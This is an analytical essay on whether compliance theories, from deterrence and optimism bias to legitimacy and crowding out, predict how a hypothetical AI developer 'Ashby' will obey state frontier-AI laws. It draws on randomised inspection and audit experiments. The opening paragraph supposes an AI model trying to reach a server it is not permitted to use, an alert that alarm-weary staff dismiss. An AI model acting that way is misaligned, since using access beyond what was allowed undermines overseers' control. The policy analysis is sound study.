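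Suppose Ashby's monitoring software reports that an AI model has tried to reach a server it has no permission to use. Staff spend two days investigating the alert and find a harmless cause. After 20 such alerts, they close each one in ten minutes. If the 21st is serious, nobody recognises it as an incident, so California's 15-day reporting period does not begin. The behavioural model predicts that the longest reporting delays will occur at developers with the longest records of harmless alarms, regardless of the size of the fine.

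The staff can reasonably take twenty harmless alarms as evidence that the next will be harmless too, as long as conditions stay the same. It would be a mistake to apply that record to a much more capable model, as Challenger's managers did when they relied on earlier flights to justify launching on a much colder morning.

*Organized Illusions* (1997), by the securities law professor Donald Langevoort, argues that executives who mislead investors often believe their own rosy statements. Optimism is useful to a company because it keeps employees working hard and partners willing to invest. Confident managers also tend to win promotion, and they soften bad news as they pass it to their superiors.

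Small distortions add up. Say that a lawyer at Ashby puts the chance of the EU's full $600 million fine at 10% if the company skips the test. The expected penalty is $60 million, so the test is worth its $30 million cost. Her estimate passes through four managers, and each trims it by a quarter because lawyers always worry too much. The board hears

10% × 0.75⁴ ≈ 3.2%

which makes the expected penalty about $19 million, and it skips the test. Nobody has lied, and the company has made a decision that costs its owners money. The fine would have to exceed $948 million to change the board's mind, as against $300 million if the board had heard the lawyer's own figure.

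This kind of optimism does not prevent formal compliance. Ashby's documents still appear on time, but they understate the risk without any intent to deceive. The model also implies that an outside evaluator who reports straight to the board would do more good than a moderate increase in the fine, because the report would not pass through the four managers.

### Fairness, posture and crowding out

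Other psychological models start from how people feel about the authority that makes the rule. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* that people obey mainly because they think the authorities treat them fairly. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter of Feldman's book *Can the Public Be Trusted?* (2025), reviews this research. Procedures seem fairer when they are consistent, accurate and neutral, and when they give people a chance to be heard. People treated this way come to regard the authority as legitimate, meaning entitled to their obedience, and may then obey rules they dislike.

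Feldman describes two explanations of why fairness has this effect. The first is that people use a fair procedure as a clue that the law itself is fair. That should matter less to Ashby, whose lawyers can read the law and judge it directly. The second is that respectful treatment makes people feel like valued members of a group. A company has no such feelings, but the executive who spent a day explaining her work to a state official may well have them.

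If Ashby's managers regard SB 53 as legitimate, the model predicts that they will run the $30 million test even if nobody would notice that they had skipped it, and that they will report doubtful incidents as well as clear ones. Cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million would not affect their compliance, but a hearing that ignored their evidence might reduce it sharply. Feldman warns that most support for the theory comes from what people say they do or intend to do, and that few experiments show that fair treatment improves compliance.

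Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, adds that people can take several attitudes, or postures, towards a regulator. The committed share its aims. Those who capitulate accept its authority without much enthusiasm. Resisters think it treats them unfairly and say so. The disengaged ignore it, and game players look for ways around its rules.

A count of violations can hide these differences. A game-playing Ashby might meet every deadline with a test designed so that no model could fail. A resisting Ashby might sue California and still test thoroughly, because it objects to the state's authority and not to testing. Feldman cites studies of Australian farming and environmental regulation, which found that game players were the least likely to do more than the rules required. Feldman's main doubt is whether a posture stays stable. Predicting compliance from a posture also requires measuring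 it first, for instance by interviewing executives before the law takes effect.

A penalty may also weaken people's existing motives to comply, an effect psychologists call crowding out. In the usual example, a group of Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents took the fine as the price of an extra half-hour. The finding is not very robust, but it contradicts the deterrence model, in which a new fine can never increase violations. California's fine could have the same effect at Ashby if its managers had seen testing as a duty and came to see skipping it as something that costs $1 million.

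The likelihood that a law will crowd out voluntary safety work depends on why people were doing it. Feldman distinguishes people who obey a law because they find the reasons for it convincing from those who obey for moral reasons or because they trust the institution behind it. An Ashby scientist who tests a model because she thinks it is dangerous will probably still think so after the law passes. A public relations director who backed the test because it made Ashby look more responsible than its rivals gains less from it once the law obliges them all to keep such promises. Crowding out should therefore most affect the voluntary measures that developers took to improve their reputations.

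Feldman doubts that anyone can predict which motive will dominate without collecting data on the particular situation. He also points out that people who comply only to avoid punishment may concentrate on what the authorities can monitor, which Becker's condition also implies.

### From one person to a company

Tyler and Valerie Braithwaite mostly studied individuals, but a release decision at Ashby involves many people. Even if a psychologist could predict each person's behaviour exactly, the company's behaviour would still depend on how it combines their decisions.

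Suppose that five managers must consider whether to run the test and that each has an 80% chance of insisting on it, independently of the others. If any one of them can block a release until the test takes place, the chance that Ashby runs it is

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

If any one of them can waive the test, all five have to insist, and the chance is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The same five people make Ashby almost perfectly reliable or rather unreliable. A survey of their attitudes could not show which.

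Ashby's managers are also unlikely to decide independently. Many people are conditional cooperators, who do their share if others do. *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* (Feldman, 2025) cites estimates that they make up 25% to 62% of participants in experiments where people choose how much to pay into a common fund. If most of Ashby's managers are like this, one senior colleague who treats the test as unimportant could lead the others to do the same, and a company that had always tested might stop within a quarter.

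Studies of whole organisations avoid some of these problems. In *A Dynamic Theory of Rule Compliance*, Martinez-Moyano, McCaffrey and Oliva built a computer model of American securities firms with three groups: producers, who sell and trade; internal controllers, such as compliance officers; and outside regulators. They drew on 2,680 disciplinary cases at the New York Stock Exchange and interviews with 20 people involved in regulation or its oversight. Producers usually followed rules that were clear and generally enforced. Most trouble arose in grey areas, where a producer under pressure to complete a deal could persuade himself that no rule applied.

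One such grey area was publicly exaggerating the value of companies to win their banking business. It was an open secret for several years, and people in the industry came to see it as normal. Ten large firms settled the resulting charges in 2003 for $1.4 billion. This looks like Vaughan's process across an industry, except that many participants knew small investors were being misled.

Controllers' ability to restrain producers depends on internal politics. Martinez-Moyano and colleagues report that researchers have found no meaningful statistical link between the formal features of compliance systems and misconduct, because firms with similar rules on paper run them very differently. Compliance officers have to persuade their colleagues that they add value, which is easier after a scandal at their own firm or another. For frontier developers, this suggests that safety staff will gain influence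 after a public incident and slowly lose it in quiet years, even if the law stays the same, and that an organisation chart would not show these changes.

### Combining the motives

If some companies respond to fines and others to fair treatment, a regulator who treats them all alike will handle some of them badly. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that the regulator begin with advice and persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves to a warning, then a civil penalty, and eventually criminal charges or the loss of a licence. When the company cooperates again, the regulator steps back down. They drew this as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, because most cases should end there.

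Persuasion comes first because it is cheap and does not insult companies that already mean to comply, which reduces the risk of crowding out. The severe sanctions at the top are meant to make persuasion credible, so the regulator seldom has to use them. The theory predicts that a polite letter will achieve more where the law behind it is harsher. For example, it predicts that Ashby will take a letter from the European Commission more seriously than one from California's attorney general.

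A calculating company can exploit the gentle first step. If Ashby expects only a warning for its first breach, it saves $30 million by skipping the test. Suppose detection would then bring scrutiny that forces it to run its next three tests, which it would otherwise have skipped, at a cost of $90 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost is $9 million, less than the $30 million saved, so Ashby still skips the first test. Responsive regulation would therefore improve a calculating company's conduct only after the regulator has caught it once, which matters if a single breach could contribute to a catastrophe.

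Feldman objects that a regulator that escalates step by step still lacks information about who will cooperate, and that the information it does have may be misleading. For example, Ashby's quick, friendly reply to a letter could come from a committed company or a game player.

Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen went further in combining the models. In *Explaining Compliance* (2011), they proposed a "holistic" model in which a firm's conduct depends on its economic, social and normative motives, its capacity to comply, its wider environment, and the regulator's behaviour. These factors also affect one another. In *When social norms and pressures are not enough*, a study of trucking companies, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham used similar causes: fear of legal punishment, social licence pressure, and managers' commitment to obeying the law and protecting the environment.

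The holistic model is probably the most realistic of these theories, and for the same reason it is the hardest to test. It lists factors to consider but does not specify how much each one counts, so a researcher could fit it to almost any record. It may be useful as a checklist to remind officials that Ashby can miss a deadline because it has three overworked lawyers, a cause that none of the single-motive models includes.

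### What the models predict for a developer

The author derived the predictions in the table from five of the models. They apply to Ashby under SB 53, with a 10% chance that the state discovers and punishes a hidden breach. Deterrence here means the fine alone. The social licence prediction assumes that customers and staff care about safety, and the legitimacy prediction assumes that Ashby's managers think the law is fair. The last column shows where models agree, because conduct in those cases can't be used to distinguish between them.

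Some of the models that agree in the table would make different predictions if the law changed. If California raised its maximum fine to $400 million, the expected penalty for skipping the test would be $40 million, so the deterrence model predicts that Ashby would start testing. The symbolic compliance model predicts more documentation but much the same test. Under the optimism model, a board told that the chance of a fine is 3.2% instead of 10% would put the expected penalty at about $13 million and carry on as before.

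| Observable act | Deterrence | Social licence | Symbolic compliance | Legitimacy | Optimism | Where models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing required documents | On time | On time | On time and polished | On time | On time, but understates the risk | All five, on timing |
| Doing the costly work that the documents describe | Skips it | Does what staff or customers would notice | Meets the wording but changes little | Does it, even unseen | Stops early, expecting a good result | Deterrence, symbolic compliance and optimism: too little work |
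| Reporting incidents promptly | Reports what would come out anyway | Reports what would come out anyway | Reports clear cases and defines doubtful ones away | Reports clear and doubtful cases | Reports late, because staff see nothing unusual | Deterrence and social licence |
| Answering investigators | Gives the minimum that avoids a larger penalty | Cooperates if the public is watching | Hands over policies and records of procedure | Volunteers information | Answers openly, with misplaced confidence | All five, that it replies; legitimacy and optimism, that it is open |
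| Holding to a safety rule when a rival is ahead | Breaks it if the gain exceeds the expected fine | Holds to it if staff or customers would object | Rewrites it and publishes a justification | Holds to it if the law requires it | Keeps it, but decides that the model is below the threshold | Deterrence, symbolic compliance and optimism: the release goes ahead; social licence and legitimacy: it waits |

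## Why legal scholars doubt that these models predict

On incident reporting alone, five of the models give four different forecasts for Ashby. Such disagreement is useful if later evidence can show which forecast was right, but some legal scholars doubt that the theories are specific enough to be tested this way. Others object that the numbers behind the forecasts are guesses, or that a pattern across many firms is weak evidence about any one of them.

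### A list of biases

Economists who study law have always known that people make mistakes, but they usually defend the rational model by saying that the mistakes are random. If some of Ashby's managers overestimate the chance of a fine and others underestimate it, the errors roughly cancel out, and the average manager acts as if she knew the true figure. In *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics*, Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998) argued that many errors run in one direction and so don't cancel out. They said that people's reasoning, willpower and selfishness are all limited, and that a model that allows for all three limits should account for conduct better, giving an economic analysis of law "with a higher R-squared".

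The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner replied in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*. His paper, *Rational Choice, Behavioral Economics, and the Law*, argued that behavioural economists had a list of biases, not a theory. He said they had collected whatever the rational model failed to explain, and that a person with all of those biases might do almost anything.

If California sues one of Ashby's rivals and every newspaper covers the case, Ashby's managers may overestimate their own chance of a fine, because people tend to think an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. But they may also underestimate it, because people tend to be optimistic about themselves. The list includes both tendencies. Without a rule for which is stronger, and by how much, the list is compatible with any estimate, and therefore with any decision about the $30 million test.

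Ginsburg and Wright, in *A Taxonomy of Behavioral Law and Economics Skepticism*, make a similar demand. Before anyone bases policy on biases, they want a theory of the conditions under which a bias will affect a decision, and proof that including it improves prediction. A higher R-squared is not necessarily proof. The measure compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

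R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

In an ordinary regression, adding another variable never lowers R² on the data used to fit the model, even if the variable has nothing to do with compliance. On new data, the extra variable can make the forecasts worse, and R² can fall below zero.

Behavioural economists can cite cases where the rational model gave a definite prediction that proved wrong. *The Growing Pains of Behavioral Law and Economics* (Ulen 1998) describes the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $20 and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Economists expected lopsided offers, such as $18 to $2, and expected the second player to accept them. In the experiments, the most common offer was an even split, and the vast majority of second players refused offers of less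 than 30%. A norm of fairness explains both results. However, the 30% figure came from the experiments themselves, so it was a prediction only for later ones.

Prentice, in *Chicago Man, K-T Man, and the Future of Behavioral Law and Economics*, defends the field by citing a "mountain of experiments" in which people deviate systematically from rational choice. This evidence answers the claim that all errors cancel out, but it doesn't do much to answer Posner, because experiments on separate biases don't settle what happens when two of them conflict. Even sympathetic scholars saw this gap. Issacharoff, who had helped to build the field, still wanted to compare its progress with the strengths of the traditional model in *Can There Be a Behavioral Law and Economics?* (1998). That model continues to dominate economic writing on law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic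 Analysis of Law*.

### Who makes the errors

Gregory Mitchell, a law professor with a doctorate in psychology, thought that legal scholars had read too much into the experiments. In *Taking Behavioralism Too Seriously?*, he disputes the claim that systematic flaws affect all human thinking. He also accused behavioural scholars of replacing the economists' perfect rationality with "equal incompetence", the assumption that everyone is equally prone to error. *Nudges, preferences, and competences* similarly argues that both schools ignore differences in competence. Mitchell was not defending the rational model. In Virginia Law's *Mitchell Examines Intersection of Law, Psychology, Social Science* (2006), he accepts that people make mistakes but denies that anyone has made the case for wholesale changes to the law's assumption of rationality.

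The objection matters for Ashby because a student in an experiment usually decides alone, within minutes, for a few dollars, while a release decision can take weeks and involve lawyers who have spent their careers estimating the risk of penalties.

Someone who forecasts averages can accept nearly all of this. For example, 100 firms might each be able to save $30 million by skipping a test, at a true 10% risk of a $400 million fine. The expected penalty is $40 million, so the rational model predicts that all 100 will run the test. If 40 of the firms wrongly put the risk at 5%, they expect a penalty of only $20 million and skip the test. A forecaster who knows the size of the optimistic group from earlier studies can predict 40 violations without assuming that everyone is optimistic, or knowing which firms are. The forecast is much less useful to an attorney general who wants to know whether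 Ashby is one of the 40.

Ulen asks for the same refinement, and adds that the rational model is better at predicting market choices than other choices. People make market choices often enough to learn from their mistakes, can compare the options in money terms, and can frequently identify a single best answer. If so, the deterrence model should be better at predicting how much computing Ashby buys than whether it reports an ambiguous log as an incident. Ashby has rarely had to make that kind of reporting decision, the options have no market price, and Ashby's lawyers may disagree about the right answer.

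Mistaking the cause of a violation can also lead to the wrong remedy. Ulen gives the example of drivers who don't wear seat belts. If they don't know the benefits, the government can advertise them. If they are overconfident about their driving, the government may do better to require air bags, which work whatever the driver believes. Similarly, if Ashby skips its test because skipping is profitable, a larger fine may help, but if its board underestimates the danger, the state may do better to require an outside evaluator.

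Pi (2024), in *The Limits of Behavioral Economics in Tort Law*, argues that the law on compensating victims should adapt to irrational people only when three narrow conditions all hold. Those who cause the harm must be systematically biased, the law must be able to express the required care as a number, and victims must be unable to take useful precautions. Punitive damages can then make biased people careful enough. Otherwise, Pi would have the law presume rationality, even though people may not be rational. Frontier AI may meet the third condition, because a victim of a biological attack could do little to prevent it. But a promise to withhold any model that gives novices "substantial" help does not meet the second, because it sets no numerical standard. Pi's argument is about how to write law, so a legislature with good legal reasons to presume rationality may still predict compliance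 badly.

### When every outcome fits

Posner's difficulty gets worse once the possible causes include reputation, norms and legitimacy. Suppose that Ashby delays a profitable release by three weeks to finish a test it promised. An economist can say that Ashby feared losing customers, and a psychologist can say that its managers thought the law was fair. If Ashby had released the model untested, both could have explained that too.

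| What Ashby does | Deterrence, including reputation | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the release and finishes the test | It expected to lose more business than the test cost | Its managers thought the law was fair |
| Releases the model without the test | It expected to lose less business than the test cost | Its managers thought the law was unfair |

If Ashby delayed the release because it feared the consequences of a breach, a larger fine would make it more likely to delay the next one too. If its managers acted from duty, a larger fine might crowd out that motive and make another delay less likely. A legislator who saw the delay and heard both explanations would therefore not know whether to raise the fine.

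Forecasters can avoid this problem by committing to values in advance. At a 10% chance of sanction under SB 53, Ashby would run the test only if it stood to lose at least $299 million in profit. An analyst who estimates the loss at $50 million to $150 million is therefore predicting that Ashby will skip the test. A range of $100 million to $500 million includes the threshold, so it yields no prediction, however sophisticated the model. Psychologists can do much the same by measuring managers' opinions of a law before it takes effect and stating how favourable those opinions must be to produce compliance.

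The flexibility objection also applies to economists' models. If a manager's utility can include the satisfaction of doing her duty, she maximises it by running a test that nobody will check, and the rational model fits that outcome too. The objection doesn't apply to the bare form of Becker's condition, which counts only the fine and the money saved. That form is easy to test, but it leaves out most of the reasons Ashby might comply.

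The explanations will be hard to separate by comparing state laws, even though New York's maximum fine for later violations will be three times California's. A developer will usually make one decision about testing a model that it sells in both states, so its conduct will reflect both laws together.

### The rule of 20, 5 and 75

Regulators also have a popular rule of thumb that 20% of the people or firms subject to a regulation will always comply, 5% will try to evade it, and the remaining 75% will comply as long as they expect the authorities to catch and punish the evaders. Writers usually attribute the rule to Chester Bowles, who ran the United States' price controls during the Second World War. It appeals to small agencies because it implies that punishing one firm in 20 will keep the other 19 compliant.

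Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation who had quoted the rule himself, went back to Bowles's memoir from the early 1970s. *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism* (Coglianese, 2023) reports that Bowles put the dishonest share at 2% or 3%. More importantly, Bowles was describing how the public, rather than firms, responded to a wartime ban on driving for pleasure, which he had observed in Connecticut before he took charge of price controls. A police officer could hardly tell a leisurely drive from a visit to a sick relative, and Bowles concluded that governments should avoid unenforceable laws. He had done no systematic research to arrive at his percentages.

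There is little reason to expect the shares to be the same for AI developers as for wartime motorists. In *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese (2022) expects them to vary between industries, rules and periods, with more resistance where violations are hard to detect and compliance is expensive. Ashby's $30 million test meets both conditions. Coglianese also cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that as many as 75% of major polluters violate their requirements each year.

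The choice of percentage makes a huge difference even with only five developers. If each has an independent 5% chance of being an evader, the chance that none of them is one is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If each has a 75% chance, like the polluters in the highest estimate, it is

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

The US government regularly surveys people about crimes committed against them, but as Coglianese points out, it collects no comparable data on corporate compliance. Prosecution counts are no substitute, because an agency that brings no cases may be overseeing an industry that complies fully or one that widely breaks the rules.

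Even without its percentages, the rule includes the plausible claim that some firms will comply only if they believe their rivals can't get away with cheating. The experiments on conditional cooperation that Feldman cites give this claim some support. It predicts that visible enforcement against one developer will make some others more careful, but not how many.

### What a firm's record reveals

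A regulator could try using each firm's own history instead of such general percentages. Feldman (2025) suggests in *Can Governments Trust Their Citizens?* that data analytics and AI could help distinguish cooperation from abuse. Regulators could then practise "differentiated trust", giving most people more freedom and concentrating enforcement where it is needed.

This approach requires a reliable way to tell who deserves trust. Feldman, Lobel and Aronson (2025), in *The Behavioral Challenges of Trust-Based Regulation*, warn that past behaviour varies in how well it predicts future compliance, depends on context, is hard to interpret statistically and raises ethical concerns. Ashby's two years of punctual quarterly summaries, for example, show that it can meet a deadline when it has little to lose by doing so, but they are weak evidence that it would report an embarrassing incident a week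 before a major release, when the report could stop the launch.

One way people make statistical mistakes is by ignoring base rates. Ulen gives the standard medical example, in which one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because false positives far outnumber real cases, but most people think that person almost certainly has it.

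The same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 20 of which will commit a serious breach next year. It has a program that uses past records to classify 90% of the offenders and 90% of the other firms correctly. The program flags 18 of the 20 offenders, but also 98 of the 980 other firms, so only 18 of the 116 flagged firms, or about 16%, will offend. If 500 firms were going to offend, 90% of the flagged firms would be offenders. The regulator therefore needs to know how common breaches are to judge how far to trust the program, and Coglianese finds that data on this are scarce.

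Even in the first case, the program would help the regulator plan inspections, because inspectors would be nearly eight times as likely to find an offender at a flagged firm as at a firm chosen at random. The regulator would be wrong to treat the flag as proof and punish all 116 flagged firms, or to give the other 884 so much freedom that they became careless. Inspecting flagged firms more often would also uncover more of their breaches, which could make their records look worse than those of equally careless firms that nobody inspected.

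### What lawyers assume about punishment

Lawyers write most regulations, but van Rooij and Fine argue in *What behavioral science teaches us about compliance* that legal training does not prepare lawyers to judge whether a rule will work. Law students learn what rules mean and how to apply them to facts. They also absorb the assumption that rules change what people do by changing what they stand to lose, and few students learn to test it.

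Van Rooij and Fine report that studies have found no conclusive evidence that stricter punishment deters crime, including corporate crime. There is also little evidence that personal liability prevents damaging or illegal behaviour. One reason may be that people can't weigh a penalty they don't know about. Even doctors and school administrators have serious gaps in their knowledge of the laws that govern their work.

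Ignorance of the law is a poor explanation for the conduct of a frontier developer's legal department, which has four safety laws to learn and good reason to read them. It is a more plausible explanation when an engineer closes an alert without knowing that it might be a reportable incident. Inconclusive evidence also doesn't establish that fines fail, because they could work well in some industries and badly in others.

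Van Rooij and Fine are more optimistic about behavioural research than Posner. They think it can explain why seat-belt mandates and workplace smoking bans succeeded while speed limits and drug prohibition failed, and they want lawyers to learn it. But these results were already known when the researchers explained them. A stronger test would be to give researchers the text of ten new laws and ask them to predict which will work.

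### Five developers and no long record

Most of these problems are worse in frontier AI. Suppose that all five developers obey a new rule in its first year. If each had a 45% chance of breaking the rule, all five would still comply about 5% of the time, so at the usual 5% significance level, a year without violations could not rule out violation rates below about 45%. The same result among 500 independent firms would rule out any rate above 0.6%.

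Estimating the size of an effect takes longer still. Say that a larger fine halves the share of late incident reports, from 40% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect, a researcher needs roughly this many reports under each fine:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

Five developers that each file one report a year would take almost 16 years to produce the reports needed, and then another 16 under the new fine. This estimate is too optimistic because it treats the reports as independent. If four developers copy the fifth's reporting policy, the researcher learns little more from all five companies' reports than from one company's.

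The conditions would not stay constant for 32 years. New models may make the test cheaper, the race between developers closer or violations easier to hide, and legislators may change the penalties, as New York did before its law took effect. None of the state acts has a long record yet, and by the time anyone has enough data to estimate how developers respond to a $1 million fine, the estimate could be out of date.

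With only five developers to study, rather than 5,000 factories, an official can find out who approves releases at each one, how those people's bonuses work and whether they respect the law. She then doesn't have to assume that the developers are all equally incompetent or apply percentages from studies of motorists. A forecast based on such knowledge could be quite specific.

The flexibility objection rules out prediction altogether, but only when forecasters leave the strength of a motive open until they know the outcome. Posner's objection has the same effect where biases conflict and nobody can say which is stronger. Mitchell's objection and the warnings of Feldman and colleagues are milder, since they allow forecasts about groups and probabilities. Such forecasts are of limited use for frontier AI, however, because an average over five companies is a poor guide to the one whose model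 might cause a catastrophe.

These doubts are weakest for forecasts of whether compliance will rise or fall, particularly where models that assume different motives agree. If a law makes skipped tests more likely to be discovered, the deterrence and social licence models both predict more testing, and the legitimacy model gives no reason to expect less as long as managers consider the checks fair. The effect of a larger fine is less certain because the models disagree about it. None of the models can yet predict the size of either effect.

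## Controlled experiments on firms, people and AI agents

To test whether firms break fewer rules when outsiders are more likely to notice, researchers have randomly chosen which firms a regulator would check. Others have tested the less certain claim that fines reduce the conduct they punish, first on parents and recently on AI agents.

### What random assignment adds

Regulators usually inspect the firms they suspect, which makes it hard to tell what an inspection achieves. Suppose a regulator oversees 50 careless plants and 50 careful ones. Without inspections, 60% of the careless plants and 10% of the careful ones would break a rule next year. An inspection lowers the careless plants' rate to 40% and has no effect on the careful ones. If the regulator inspects only the careless plants, a researcher will find violations at 40% of the inspected plants and 10% of the others, and might wrongly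 conclude that inspections cause violations.

Comparing each plant with its own past has a different flaw. Inspectors often arrive after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without an inspection.

If the regulator tosses a coin for each plant instead, about half the plants in each group will be careless. Violations will occur at 35% of the uninspected plants and 25% of the inspected ones. The groups differ only by chance and inspection, so the gap of ten percentage points is a fair estimate of the average effect of inspection. But a regulator who could recognise the careless plants and inspect only those would cut their violation rate by 20 percentage points, so a randomised experiment can understate what a well-informed regulator achieves.

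### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which an audit could be bought for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them.

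The researchers and the regulator changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, when other plants were paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
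4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut these false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

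Psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't judge it impartially. Assigning auditors at random might have fixed that problem too, so honest reports don't prove that money was the cause. But auditors' reported readings jumped at the start of the second year, when the planned change was to tie their pay to accuracy. Duflo and colleagues treat this as evidence that the bonus mattered, but not as an experimental result, because the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the other three parts.

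The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary). Part of that estimate comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

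These last two results are consistent because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The plants seem to have responded to the penalties they actually faced, as Becker's condition predicts. If respect for the law had been their main motive, more of them should have come down to the limit. A researcher who counted only violations would have missed most of these cuts and concluded that the reform had failed.

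The old system resembles symbolic compliance, except that the regulator in Gujarat knew the audits were worthless. In Edelman's account of American employers, judges came to accept the paperwork as proof of compliance. The Gujarat regulator's knowledge may have made the problem easier to fix.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the forecast that firms will at least file the documents a law requires. About 30% of plants submitted no audit each year, with or without the reform, even though they risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, so the true rate of defiance was lower.

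### More inspections

The same researchers also tested extra government inspections in Gujarat. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, each plant in the treatment group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. In practice, inspections rose from about two a year to four, according to preliminary results from 3ie (2019), a funder of the work.

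Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling inspections raised compliance only slightly, which they attribute to the random choice of plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a mathematical model fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

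In Becker's condition, p is the chance of a sanction, not of a visit, and doubling visits to mostly moderate polluters may hardly raise it. This result therefore doesn't necessarily count against deterrence. With only five or so frontier developers, a regulator doesn't need to choose carefully which company to visit, but it does need to know which tests and logs to ask for. Duflo and colleagues found that even Gujarat's experienced regulator had poor information about what its plants were emitting.

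Norway's environmental agency ran a smaller experiment on about 2,000 companies that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. The agency had barely enforced the rules on hazardous substances in these products before 2007. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 534 audits from the next few years. In 114 of these, chosen at random, an official visited the company and filled in a form. In the other 420, the company filled in the same form itself.

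Officials found violations at 54% of the companies they visited, but only 30% of the companies that audited themselves reported any. The two groups should have had the same true rate of violations, so even if the officials missed nothing, 24 of every 54 offending companies that audited themselves reported no violations. Telle calls this evasive reporting but allows that some companies may not have known the rules. The deterrence model would explain the evasion, and the sociological accounts of firms that don't notice their own problems would explain the ignorance. Either explanation suggests that the American state laws on frontier AI could miss incidents, because they rely on developers to report their own.

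Audits also reduced later violations, which were found at 26% of companies audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. Visits lowered the rate by 28 percentage points, and self-audits lowered it by 12.

The agency had also written to randomly chosen companies to announce that it would audit more often. If the threat of an audit deters violations, those companies should have had fewer. They had more, at 41% against 33%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting for the year and type of company reduced the gap to two percentage points, and the estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of about ten points.

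Telle thinks the letter may have failed because the agency normally warns offenders first and punishes them only if they ignore the warning. A company that expects a second chance, as Ashby would under responsive regulation, has little reason to obey until an inspector catches it. But companies may also not have read or believed the letter. The version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* (Telle, 2013) reports the same three findings.

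California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but that the agency hadn't picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

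The California study is the most direct evidence that an inspection can produce substantive compliance, because it measured injuries rather than paperwork. It doesn't clearly show why managers complied. They may have feared a second visit, or the inspector may have pointed out a hazard that everyone at the plant had stopped noticing. If managers acted out of fear, a credible threat of a visit could be enough to get Ashby to run the test it promised, but if they needed someone to point out the hazard, an inspector would have to visit.

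These four experiments bear on p in Becker's condition, but none tested F by varying the size of a fine. Yet the size of the fine was the most visible change California's and New York's legislators made when they amended their bills.

### The day-care fine

*A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), reports the main experiment in which a penalty increased the conduct it punished. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier level. The centres dropped the fine in the 17th week, but parents kept coming late.

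Many psychologists read this as crowding out, in which the fine relieved parents of their guilt about keeping a teacher waiting. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they were often late, and might have feared losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst penalty was small. If so, the parents behaved as Becker would predict, and the fine increased lateness by lowering the penalty they expected.

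The two explanations have different implications for Ashby. If its managers test out of duty, stating any fine could weaken that motive. If they test because they imagine terrible legal consequences, only a small fine would weaken it. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small, at 0.005% of Ashby's turnover. For a parent who earns $30,000 a year, the same proportion would be $1.50, about half the day-care fine. A lawsuit would cost Ashby much more than the fine.

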